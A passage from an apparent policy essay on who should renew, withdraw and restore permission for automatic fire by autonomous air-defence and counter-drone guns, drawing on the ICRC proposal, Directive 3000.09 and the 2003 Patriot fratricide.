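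The senior review comes closest to a rule on renewal, but it doesn't cover most of the weapons discussed here. The ICRC's proposal comes closest to a rule on withdrawal, since it requires someone who can switch the weapon off in time. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions. Both cover stopping the weapon, but not which officer must cancel the permission to fire or who may restore it afterwards.

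The counter-drone memorandum could unintentionally make withdrawal harder. Suppose that a base's permission for automatic fire lapses on a Friday and the gun detachment asks to renew it. If the memorandum's rule on refusals applies, an officer who refuses has to sign an explanation, send it to the task force and have it recorded as a risk of inaction. The published accounts mention no comparable paperwork for approving a renewal, so most officers deciding late on a Friday will approve it.

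A better rule would require a signature both to renew a permission and to refuse renewal. An officer who renewed it would record the current traffic, the software version, and any near misses or attackers the gun had failed to engage since the last renewal. An officer who refused would estimate what the base might lose by waiting. Both officers would then have to consider both kinds of error, and their successors could see which assumptions to check.

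Withdrawal has to be quicker in an emergency. Anyone who can see that the gun is about to hit the wrong thing should be able to stop automatic fire without asking permission, but only the commander should be able to restore it. The withdrawal order also has to specify what the crew may do until then. The US Air Force's 2003 order to the Patriot batteries allowed them to do almost nothing. A narrower order could have stopped fire at anything that might be an aircraft while keeping some defence against ballistic missiles. However, it would not have protected a jet that the computer mislabelled as a ballistic missile, as it had mislabelled the F/A-18.
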